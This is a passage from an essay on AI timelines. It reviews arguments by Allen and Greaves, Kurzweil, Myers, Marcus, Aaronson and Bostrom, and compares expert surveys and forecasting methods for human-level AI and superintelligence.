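Allen and Greaves used the term "complexity brake" for the third premise's claim that understanding intelligence gets harder as research advances. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves thought the brain was an extreme case, because evolution had shaped each of its structures for a particular job. They expected the brake to determine the pace of progress for the foreseeable future, but not forever, since the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics.

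A year earlier the neurologist Steven Novella had made a similar point in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He accepted that some technologies improve exponentially, and thought the Human Genome Project was a perfect example of this for Kurzweil to use. Decoding the last tenth of the genome was about as hard as the first, so faster machines led directly to faster progress. But with other problems, he argued, each small gain is much harder than the one before. As an illustration, he suggested that each one percent improvement might be ten times as difficult as the last.

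Suppose research capacity doubles every year, but each additional one percent of the problem is ten times as hard as the last. Capacity takes about 3.3 years to grow tenfold, because 2^3.3 is about 10, so researchers gain roughly one percent every 3.3 years. Progress is linear even though capacity grows exponentially, and a complete solution takes about 330 years. If each step were only twice as hard as the last, it would take about a century. The date therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the difficulty grows, which nobody had measured for the brain.

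AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* makes the same complaint about the whole argument. Allen claimed that progress was slow and that there was a long way to go, but we can't infer from either claim whether researchers will get there by a particular year. We would need some measure of how far brain science and AI had come and how fast they were moving, and others with at least as much expertise disagreed with Allen about both. The complaint seems right to me about the end-of-century prediction, which rested only on a sense that the problem was enormous.

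Novella's example of diminishing returns was speech recognition, which had improved more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. Neural networks soon made it much more accurate. A field can seem to have reached diminishing returns when its researchers only need a different method.

### Kurzweil's reply

Allen and Greaves had said that scientific breakthroughs don't arrive when people predict them. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month with his usual comparison to a gas, which is predictable as a whole even though single events in it are not.

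Kurzweil's point holds when progress comes from many small events. It is less helpful if AI depends on a few large ones, as Allen and Greaves thought when they wrote of "new Nobel-quality theories". Suppose discoveries arrive at random, but at a steady average rate. The typical spread in the time until the nth discovery, as a share of the average time, is then 1 divided by the square root of n. If the goal requires 10,000 small discoveries, the spread is one percent and a forecaster can do very well. If it requires five, the spread is 45 percent, even if the forecaster knows both the rate and the number required. Kurzweil's point therefore works well for computer chips, where many engineers each contribute a little, but may not work for theories of the mind.

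His second point was that software improves too. He cited a production-planning problem studied by the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Over those fifteen years, hardware speed doubled every eighteen months on average, and the speed of the algorithms doubled about once a year.

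This is a good answer to anyone who thinks software always lags behind hardware, but it concerns only one problem, and an unusually well-defined one. Mathematicians in 1988 could already state it exactly and knew how to solve it, given enough time. Allen and Greaves had said that running today's software faster would not be enough, and in 2011 nobody could have written a program that would understand a novel, even if it had 82 years to run.

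Kurzweil's third point was that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen claimed, because its design has to fit in the genome. He had been making this argument for years and had already quarreled with biologists over it.

### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

The human genome has three billion base pairs, each carrying two bits, so it holds about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that a computer could compress it to about 50 million bytes without losing anything. He attributed half of that to the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

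Kurzweil knew that a finished brain contains far more information than this. In *One Half an Argument*, an earlier piece for Edge, he put the compressed genome at 23 million bytes and estimated that a description of the brain's connections alone would be a million times larger. He argued that the genome can be so much smaller because it specifies processes that begin at random and then organise themselves. He also thought that much of the brain's structure is repeated. A module of four types of neuron occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, and a more complicated module occurs about a billion times in the cortex.

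The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked the argument in August 2010, in a post that Gizmodo republished as *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He thought its main premise was "utterly false", because the genome doesn't contain the brain's design. It contains molecular tools, along with rules for when cells use them, and the brain develops as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids. Its sequence doesn't reveal what it does. Biologists had to find that out by experiment, and they can't understand it without understanding several other proteins that it works with. Myers thought that anyone who wanted to start from the genome would have to simulate the whole of development, when nobody could yet predict how a protein folds. (AI has since become very good at predicting the folded shape, though this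 is much less than knowing everything a protein does.)

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome, and had meant only that the amount of information in the genome limits the amount in the brain before it interacts with its environment. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) argued that measuring the starting point of a process can't put a limit on how complex the result will be. Otherwise, we could count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that Microsoft Word must be simple.

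On this narrow point Kurzweil has the better of it. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x. Then, apart from a small constant,

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(cell and physics) + K(input)

The first term is the genome. The second covers the machinery of the fertilised egg and the physical laws that govern it, and the third covers everything from outside, including chance events. Interactions between cells can make the brain look far more complicated than the genome, but they can't add to the brain's shortest description unless something new enters through the other two terms. Something new does enter in Myers's chip example, because programmers wrote Word and put it on the computer. Word therefore corresponds to what a brain learns, not to the design it starts with.

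Novella's objection is better, because it concerns that third term. He pointed out that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also doubted that the modules simply repeat, since each has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body. Novella thought Kurzweil might be right about the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that matches the visual field, but not about the areas that handle abstract thought. Myers likewise observed that neurons of the same type share many features but are never identical, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences.

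A small genome doesn't imply a simple adult brain. It does suggest that a fairly compact design can become intelligent if it receives enough of the right input, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build one. Allen and Greaves say that evolution has precisely shaped every structure in the brain. If they mean that each circuit has its own specification, the genome is too small for that to be true.

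Kurzweil couldn't get a date from the argument, because a short program can be extremely hard to find. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can work out the best opening move from them. I think Myers's strongest objection is a related one that has nothing to do with genes. Kurzweil had no measure of how much we know about the brain, how much we need to know or how fast we are learning it, so his readers learned very little from the word "exponential". AI Impacts made the same complaint about Allen, and it is fair in both cases.

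### What machines could not do

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both at New York University, based their case mostly on the mistakes that programs made. Marcus also criticised Kurzweil's theory of the mind in The New Yorker. He thought of the mind as a "kluge", a clumsy assembly of parts that works well enough. If that is right, researchers are unlikely to reproduce it by finding one module and repeating it many times.

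In another New Yorker article, in 2012, Marcus wrote that he thought the deep learning results that had begun to excite people like Howard were real progress on a small part of the problem. The networks had no way to represent causal relationships, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms. He expected them to have trouble with abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to", and saw no obvious way for them to reason logically.

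In a hospital's records, fever and infection tend to occur together. A program that learns this can predict either one from the other, but it can't learn from the pattern alone that curing the infection will bring down the fever, while cooling the patient won't cure the infection. More records of the same kind won't help, because they don't show what happens when somebody intervenes.

Davis and Marcus gave their best-known examples in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They asked whether Prince William was taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. People find these questions very easy, and hardly anyone writes down the answers, so a program that learns from text may never come across them.

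Davis and Marcus also tested Google Translate on the word "working", which has different German translations for a person labouring and a machine functioning. The program got "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working" right. But when they put a few more words between the noun and the verb, as in "The electrician who came to fix the telephone is working", it translated the sentence to mean that the electrician was functioning properly. It had apparently relied on which words tend to appear close together rather than on any knowledge of electricians.

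Neural networks had beaten the best human players at Go by 2018, but Marcus argued that year in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that their learning was shallower than their scores suggested. One of his examples was the video game *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall. A network could play it very well and then fail after researchers moved the paddle slightly, a change that a person who knows what a paddle is for would hardly notice.

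Anyone can check these examples, which gives them an advantage over the complexity brake. Language models now handle the pin and the carrot without trouble. But a mistake made in 2015 shows only what programs lacked at the time. To argue that superintelligence would arrive late, Davis and Marcus also had to claim that larger networks and more data would not fix the problem. They had reasons for this claim, such as the point about causes, but no proof.

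Davis also questioned what would happen after human-level AI. His *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence* (2015) reviewed the book in which Nick Bostrom argued that an almost omnipotent superintelligence would follow fairly soon. According to *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Davis objected to the idea that intelligence is "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value". If he is right, a machine won't pass the human level in everything at once. It may be far better than us at algebra and worse at running a kitchen. ASI as defined here requires superiority in virtually all domains, so it wouldn't arrive until machines surpassed us in the important domain where progress is slowest. That is a reason to expect a longer gap between AGI and ASI, but not to think the gap can't close.

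### Possible, but perhaps millennia away

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already taken a more extreme view in a 2008 blog post called *The Singularity Is Far*. He didn't expect the singularity by 2045, or even by 2300, though he thought it was compatible with all the known laws of physics and might happen if humans survived long enough. He liked Kurzweil's values, and agreed that people should overcome disease and death if they could. He also thought that a machine that demanded its rights with originality and wit ought to get them.

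Aaronson's main reason came from theoretical computer science, where researchers get used to stating a problem with perfect clarity and having no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that someone has to answer first. He thought a great many such questions stood between researchers and human-level AI. He noted that mathematicians did eventually prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but that even the best of them could not say beforehand how far away the proof was.

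Aaronson had also worked on AI, including a team of football-playing robots, from which he learned little about intelligence "but a great deal about how to make robots pass a ball". He thought the field was making exciting progress but still had a very long way to go, and he complained that people talked as if a field must either be failing or be about to reach its final goal. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia", though surprises were possible along the way.

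He also doubted that superintelligence would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Every computer above a fairly low threshold can simulate every other, though slowly. He suspected that minds were similar, so a superintelligent machine might think ten thousand times faster than we do, but we could still follow its thoughts given enough time. In Vinge's terms, he could accept weak superhumanity but found the strong kind harder to accept. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a simulation that takes a billion years is of no use to anyone trying to follow it.

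Aaronson's suggestion that superintelligence is millennia away conflicts with his claim that nobody can see how far away it is. If nobody can see that, it might be close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this objection in the comments under the post. He thought that Aaronson had confused not knowing how to build AI with knowing that it was difficult. Heavier-than-air flight, he wrote, had looked fifty years off or impossible even when it was five years off. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, pointed out that hardly any human goal has taken millennia of steady progress.

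Aaronson later conceded much of this. In *On being wrong about AI*, a December 2023 post, he wrote that he had thought he was being radically uncertain when he said AI might take thousands of years. His mistake was to put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, which in practice meant treating his ignorance as a reason to expect things to stay much the same.

### Building without understanding

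Most of these arguments depend on the assumption that people have to understand intelligence before they can build it. Allen and Greaves made this explicit when they wrote that we can't create the necessary software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". In their argument, the complexity brake slows AI only because it slows that understanding.

Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, attacked the assumption almost at once. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that scanning lets us model and simulate systems that we don't understand. Allen and Greaves had tried to rule this out with the example of a bird, but the example doesn't fully do so. Simulating a bird's flight requires knowing how feathers, muscles and air behave, but it may not require a theory of flight. A simulated brain would need an accurate account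 of neurons, which would be very hard to get, but possibly not an account of thought. Evolution is a more general counterexample, since it produced human intelligence without any understanding of it, though it took a very long time.

Neural networks offered a quicker way to do something similar. Their designers have to understand the training procedure, but not how a network does what it learns to do. Progress over the following decade came largely from making networks bigger and training them on more data. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that this progress had been "almost entirely empirical", and that researchers still didn't understand well enough why deep learning works to predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

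Some experts who replied to Aaronson's post were just as frank. Davis wrote that he had not foreseen the boom in generative AI in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, recalled that in 2010 researchers thought they understood learning fairly well, and that their theory suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. He concluded that they had greatly overestimated both their grasp of the theory and the complexity of human intelligence.

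Allen and Greaves could still be right about the brain, which neuroscientists are a long way from understanding, and about some abilities resisting this approach until somebody has a better theory. But their case depended on the complexity brake slowing all three routes, and on the third, engineers got much further than Allen and Greaves expected without the science that was supposed to come first. Progress there depended heavily on computing power, the one trend Kurzweil had charted well.

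## The case that nobody can know the date

Nick Bostrom, Urban's example of a timing agnostic, began with an argument quite like Kurzweil's. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) set out the case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. Using the same kind of calculation as Kurzweil's, Bostrom put the brain's capacity at no more than about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Hans Moravec had estimated only 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina, whose work engineers knew how to reproduce. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹², about six doublings short of Moravec's figure and sixteen short of Bostrom's upper limit. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

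Bostrom trusted the trend much less than Kurzweil did. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Chips might well keep improving after 2012, but nobody could use the law to argue that they would. After that, a forecaster would have to ask what was physically feasible, and we can know what people could build without knowing when they will build it. The software was even harder to date. Bostrom expected researchers to borrow the brain's basic learning principles, which neuroscientists might understand in about fifteen years, and he called that figure "a wild guess".

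Bostrom's hardware forecast did well. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure within the years he had given, but that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. On software, he was right to prefer networks that learn over hand-written rules, but he misjudged which training method would succeed. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard way of training such networks, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons, and engineers went on to train today's language models with it.

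In 2008 Bostrom said he had chosen the word "case" because someone could also make a case against an early date. Overall, he gave superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Ernest Davis reviewed, relied even less on trends. In it he wrote that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and some chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. In 2025 he said he couldn't rule out superintelligence within a year or two.

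### Why experience doesn't help much

Research on experts gives some support to Bostrom's caution. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used psychologists' findings about the tasks on which expert judgement is reliable. Experts do best when a task repeats, when they can divide it into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster makes a prediction every day and learns the result the next, while someone who forecasts human-level AI may do so only once and die before learning the answer. Of the ten features Armstrong and Sotala listed, only one clearly favours AI forecasters, which is that everybody expects them to make some mistakes.

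A researcher with thirty years in the field therefore knows a great deal about AI but has had hardly any practice at predicting when it will reach human level. Forecasters can partly make up for this by building a model and testing it on predictions that can be checked sooner. Kurzweil did some of this, but a surprising number of people relied on intuition.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that reliably follows from enough work and money, and we can usually predict it fairly well. Video games involve a lot of creative work, but publishers' release dates, though often too hopeful, are seldom ridiculous. Moore's law, with its many small contributions, is perhaps the best example of grind. Insight is a new and unexpected idea needed to solve a problem, and more money doesn't reliably bring it sooner.

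Someone who predicts AI from computing power assumes that the remaining work is steady work that needs no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala thought such forecasters had to show that this was true, and that many of them didn't. They gave Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example, which is a little unfair because Bostrom discussed the software at length. But his date did depend on a guess about how soon neuroscientists would learn certain principles, the kind of guess Armstrong and Sotala distrusted.

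The distinction is a matter of degree, and people may not know in advance which kind of problem they have. Allen and Greaves thought AI needed new theories of the mind. Much of the progress that followed came from larger networks and more data, which is mostly grind, though designing the networks took some insight. Nobody in 2011 could have shown that this approach would work so well. A careful forecaster at the time had to allow that existing methods might produce much more progress or might soon stall, and those two possibilities lead to very different dates.

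### What happened to the Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to show how hard it is to predict insight. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone would predict when mathematicians would prove it. They thought AI might be even harder to predict, because nobody knew which insights it still needed, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was precisely stated and lacked only a proof. Armstrong and colleagues reused the example in 2014.

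On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers and confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

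The Riemann hypothesis still works as an example for Armstrong and Sotala's point about predicting the date. They took the problem's age as a hint that it wasn't about to be solved. A common rule of thumb lets us put a rough number on that hint. If all we know about a problem is that it has been open for T years, its chance of being solved in the next t years is t/(T + t). In 2012 the hypothesis was 153 years old, so the rule gave it a 14/167 chance, or about 8 percent, of being solved by 2026. Someone who used this rule would have thought a proof by now unlikely, but not wildly so, and could not have named 2026 as the date.

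The way Alpöge and Claude found the proof is harder to classify as either grind or insight. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof also took an enormous amount of labour. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it unreadable.

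Years of work on chips, data and training produced a system that could supply part of an insight. If such work can produce insights, a forecaster who can predict its progress has some basis for predicting them. But the forecaster would also need to know how much computing a particular insight requires, and nobody knew that in 2012. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof, while many of the ideas that might improve AI have no such test. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis remains a good example of an advance whose date nobody could have predicted, but it no longer supports the assumption that insights must come from humans.

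### Ninety-five dated predictions

Past forecasts might show whether experts have any skill at predicting AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, searched the literature from 1950 to 2012 and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, 62 by experts and 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the author gave a range.

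Seven of the predictions were for dates after 2100. Without those, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 26 years for the experts' dates and 27 for the non-experts'. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and colleagues found no sign that the predictions were converging and no evidence that experts' predictions differed from non-experts'.

The figure of 26 years probably overstates how far experts disagreed at any one time, because the predictions came from six different decades. If everyone had always said "twenty years from now", and people had made this prediction at a steady rate from 1950 to 2012, the predicted dates would run from 1970 to 2032 and have a standard deviation of about 18 years, even though no two people writing in the same year would have disagreed. However, the figure also leaves out the seven latest dates, which would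 have made it larger.

"Twenty years from now" was a popular answer. Over a third of the predictions, by experts and non-experts alike, put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that twenty years is close enough to get attention but leaves time for breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine. He adds that it may also be about as long as the forecaster has left to work, so a bold prediction carries little risk to their reputation.

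Kevin Kelly, who wrote *The Singularity Is Always Near*, had made the related suggestion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy. Only 12 fell within five years of the author's expected death, which is evidence against Kelly's idea.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they looked much like the rest. This similarity is a good reason to distrust the method behind them, but it doesn't show that the later predictions will fail too. If people keep predicting that AI is twenty years away, they will be wrong each time until it is.

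People who publish predictions may also be unrepresentative of experts in general. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and fewer than one in five expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years. Finding out what experts in general think requires surveying them, including those who would never publish a prediction.

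### The survey of 2012 and 2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is the best-known survey of this period. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents by what year they would give HLMI a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, assuming that no great disaster interrupted science. They then asked how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years.

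They sent the questions to four groups. One had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many of the participants were critical of large claims and Dreyfus was a main speaker. Another had attended two conferences on AGI at Oxford in December 2012. The others were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. These are the median answers, meaning that half of the respondents gave a lower figure and half a higher one:

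| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
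| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

People usually quote the bottom row, but it depends heavily on who answered. Of the 170 respondents, 72 came from the AGI conferences. They had chosen to attend meetings about building AGI, and they gave the earliest date for an even chance of achieving it. The other three groups said 2048 or 2050. The average for the whole sample was later, at 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and some people chose very distant ones.

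People who thought the whole subject confused may not have answered Müller and Bostrom's survey. Dreyfus refused, writing to them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them by personal email, and three responded. Two expected HLMI earlier than their group did, and the third was between the median and the average. Müller and Bostrom correctly said that they had found no support for the worry about bias, but three replies could hardly have provided any.

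Müller and Bostrom described their survey as a way to gauge opinion, not as a source of well-founded predictions. In his book, Bostrom said that a 10 percent chance of still having no high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2075, or even in 2100, seemed too low to him. He also thought that superintelligence would probably follow HLMI sooner than the respondents expected.

### Why 2060 is not the experts' date

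Urban wanted to give his readers the median expert's date for superintelligence, but the survey didn't include that question. Respondents had estimated how likely superintelligence was within two years and within thirty years of HLMI, but not how long the gap would have to be for an even chance. Urban guessed that their median answer would have been about twenty years, and he added this to 2040 to get 2060.

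Twenty years is a reasonable guess, since a straight line from 10 percent at two years to 75 percent at thirty crosses 50 percent at about nineteen. The mistake is in the addition, because medians don't generally add up. Suppose HLMI is equally likely to arrive in 2025, 2040 or 2070, and superintelligence is equally likely to follow after 2, 20 or 50 years. The medians are 2040 and 20 years. There are nine equally likely combinations:

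| | 2 years later | 20 years later | 50 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI in 2025 | 2027 | 2045 | 2075 |
| HLMI in 2040 | 2042 | 2060 | 2090 |
| HLMI in 2070 | 2072 | 2090 | 2120 |

The median of the nine dates is 2072, and only four of them fall by 2060. The true median is later than the sum of the two medians because a long delay in either step pushes the date back much more than a short one brings it forward. The medians would add up exactly if the short gap always followed the early date and the long gap always followed the late one. That may be partly true, since whatever makes HLMI easy could make the next step easy too, but the survey had no question about it.

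The sum also doesn't come from any single expert, since the person who gave the median answer to the first question may have been far from the median on the second. For the hundred most-cited authors alone, Urban's method gives 2050 plus 30 years, or 2080. The survey's second question was about surpassing people in most professions, which is less than ASI as defined here, so a date for ASI should be somewhat later.

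### How later answers moved

Urban also reported a poll by James Barrat, who wrote a book on the dangers of AI. Barrat asked people at one of Ben Goertzel's AGI conferences whether AGI would arrive by 2030, by 2050, by 2100, later or never. Forty-two percent chose 2030 and another 25 percent chose 2050. These results are close to what Müller and Bostrom heard from people at similar conferences, so they are better evidence of that community's views than of the views of AI researchers in general.

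Oren Etzioni, who ran the AI institute that Paul Allen had founded, thought such samples were misleading. In 2016 he asked the fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive, using Bostrom's definition, and published the results in *MIT Technology Review*. Eighty replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent said 10 to 25 years, and 67.5 percent said more than 25 years. Nearly all the others said never. Etzioni concluded that most experts thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable future.

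But Etzioni's results hardly conflict with the earlier survey. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's sample had given HLMI an even chance only by 2050, with superintelligence later still, so most of them could also have chosen "more than 25 years", which in 2016 meant after 2041. Etzioni's widest category included both people who expected superintelligence in 2045 and people who expected it in 2500.

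Much larger surveys followed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report on surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15 percent of those contacted. It defined HLMI as unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's definition. The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anybody did it. The combined forecasts gave these dates for an even chance:

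| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date was 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey, but the questions and respondents were different, so the later date shouldn't be read as a loss of confidence. The later surveys are easier to compare with one another. The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. It was sensible for researchers to change their minds, but they would have had less reason to if they had foreseen the new systems.

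The difference between the columns is even more striking, at 69 years in the 2023 forecasts. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it. Grace and her colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ so much. They point out that the HLMI question asked people to assume that nothing badly disrupted science, and that the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, but neither seems enough to explain the gap.

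The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving, and others gave the chance that it would arrive by a given year. In 2023 the first group put an even chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. This is better evidence for the agnostics than the disagreement between experts. Experts may disagree because one knows more than another, but if a change of wording doubles the answer, the respondents probably have no settled view about the date.

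Respondents were more consistent about what would happen after HLMI. In 2023 they gave a median 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60 percent chance after thirty years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had said 10 and 75 percent. Most researchers in both surveys thought a very fast step to superintelligence was unlikely, but few dismissed it.

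### What an agnostic believes

It is easy to hear "nobody knows" as a refusal to answer, but an agnostic in Bostrom's sense has an answer, which is a spread of probability over many dates. Here are three invented people and their views on when ASI will arrive:

| | By 2035 | 2036–2060 | 2061–2100 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Agnostic | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
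| Skeptic | 2% | 8% | 40% | 50% |

The agnostic disagrees with both the optimist and the skeptic and should be willing to bet against them. Suppose someone offers to pay $10 for every $1 staked if ASI arrives by 2035. By her own figures, the agnostic expects to get back $2 for each $1 and should accept. The skeptic expects 20 cents and should refuse. If the payout is only $2, the agnostic should refuse too, but the optimist should still accept.

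She also has to revise her probabilities consistently as evidence comes in. If 2035 passes without ASI, she divides her remaining figures by 0.8, and the chance for 2036–2060 rises from 25 to about 31 percent. Or suppose AI researchers achieve something three times as likely if ASI is coming by 2035 as it is otherwise. Her 20 percent chance of ASI by 2035 then becomes (3 × 0.2)/(3 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 43 percent. So Bostrom was consistent when he stressed late dates in 2014 and said in 2025 that he couldn't rule out very early ones. AI had improved a great deal in the meantime, and someone who held a wide range of dates in 2014 ought to have shifted towards the early end.

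One event can't show whether a spread like this was right. If ASI arrives in 2034, the agnostic gave that 20 percent, and if it arrives in 2090, her forecast allowed for that too. But we can still compare her forecast with others. An arrival in 2034 would favour hers over the skeptic's by ten to one, and the optimist's over hers by three to one. This works only if she has given numbers. Phrases like "a fairly sizeable chance" are much harder to test, and in 2014 Bostrom mostly used phrases. His 2008 statement is better, though "less than 50 percent by 2033" is also consistent with a chance of one in a thousand.

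The agnostics' reasons also don't show that nobody *can* know the date. They show that forecasters had poor methods and little feedback up to about 2012, and both could improve. The later surveys asked about dozens of smaller achievements, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. Many of these forecasts fall due within a few years, so researchers can learn from them in a way they couldn't from a single prediction for 2050. Forecasting may also get easier as the event approaches, just as it is easier to say when a house will be finished once the roof is on. The comparison is imperfect because builders, unlike AI researchers, know what the finished product needs.

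### Is it enough that nobody can rule it out?

A skeptic may object that agnostics say very little about an early date if they say only that we can't rule it out. That means only that the probability is above zero, and it could still be one in a million. We also can't rule out that a large asteroid will hit the Earth next year, and we don't rearrange our lives around it.

Bostrom's answer is that preparing for something doesn't require us to think it likely. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that an intelligence explosion would deserve the most serious study even if we knew that its probability was only moderately small. The reasoning is the same as for insurance. Let p be the chance that superintelligence arrives in the period we are planning for, s the chance that our preparation then prevents a disaster, L the loss from the disaster and C the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile if

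p × s × L > C

Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion and has a one in a hundred chance of preventing a loss of $10 trillion. Then s × L is $100 billion, and the programme is worth its cost if p is more than 1 percent. The expected benefit is $20 billion at the invented agnostic's 20 percent and $2 billion at the skeptic's 2 percent, so the programme is worth its cost in both cases. At one in a million, the expected benefit is $100,000, far less than the cost.

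So the reply works only for someone who has a reason to put the probability at a few percent or more, and "can't rule it out" isn't such a reason. Müller and Bostrom tried to do without one at the end of their paper, where they said they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for us. But not knowing a reason against something doesn't make it probable. The 1998 argument was better because it rested on claims about the world that a skeptic can examine and dispute, namely that computers would soon have about as much power as a brain and that the brain's learning methods were probably simple enough for people to discover.

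The formula can also mislead. If L is the extinction of humanity, someone can make it so large that even a tiny p seems to justify any expense. The same argument would work for any imaginable catastrophe, and we can't spend everything on all of them. The value of s matters too. Somebody who tried to make superintelligence safe in 1970 would probably have achieved little, having no idea what kind of machine to prepare for. Skeptics who expected a long wait could reasonably say that the work would be more useful later, when people knew more about the systems.

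The philosopher Toby Ord takes this argument seriously but doesn't accept that we should wait. In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. He thought it less likely to come within nine months, but couldn't rule that out. He wanted governments to hedge against an early arrival, and also to start on institutions and treaties that may take many years to build and will matter most if AI comes late. A wide range of possible dates is a reason to do both kinds of work, rather than favour the kind that suits a single date. Ord also warned that uncertainty doesn't let people choose the most convenient date. A minister who would rather not act can find respectable experts who say 2060, but the uncertainty makes 2030 credible too.

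## Dreyfus on what computers lack

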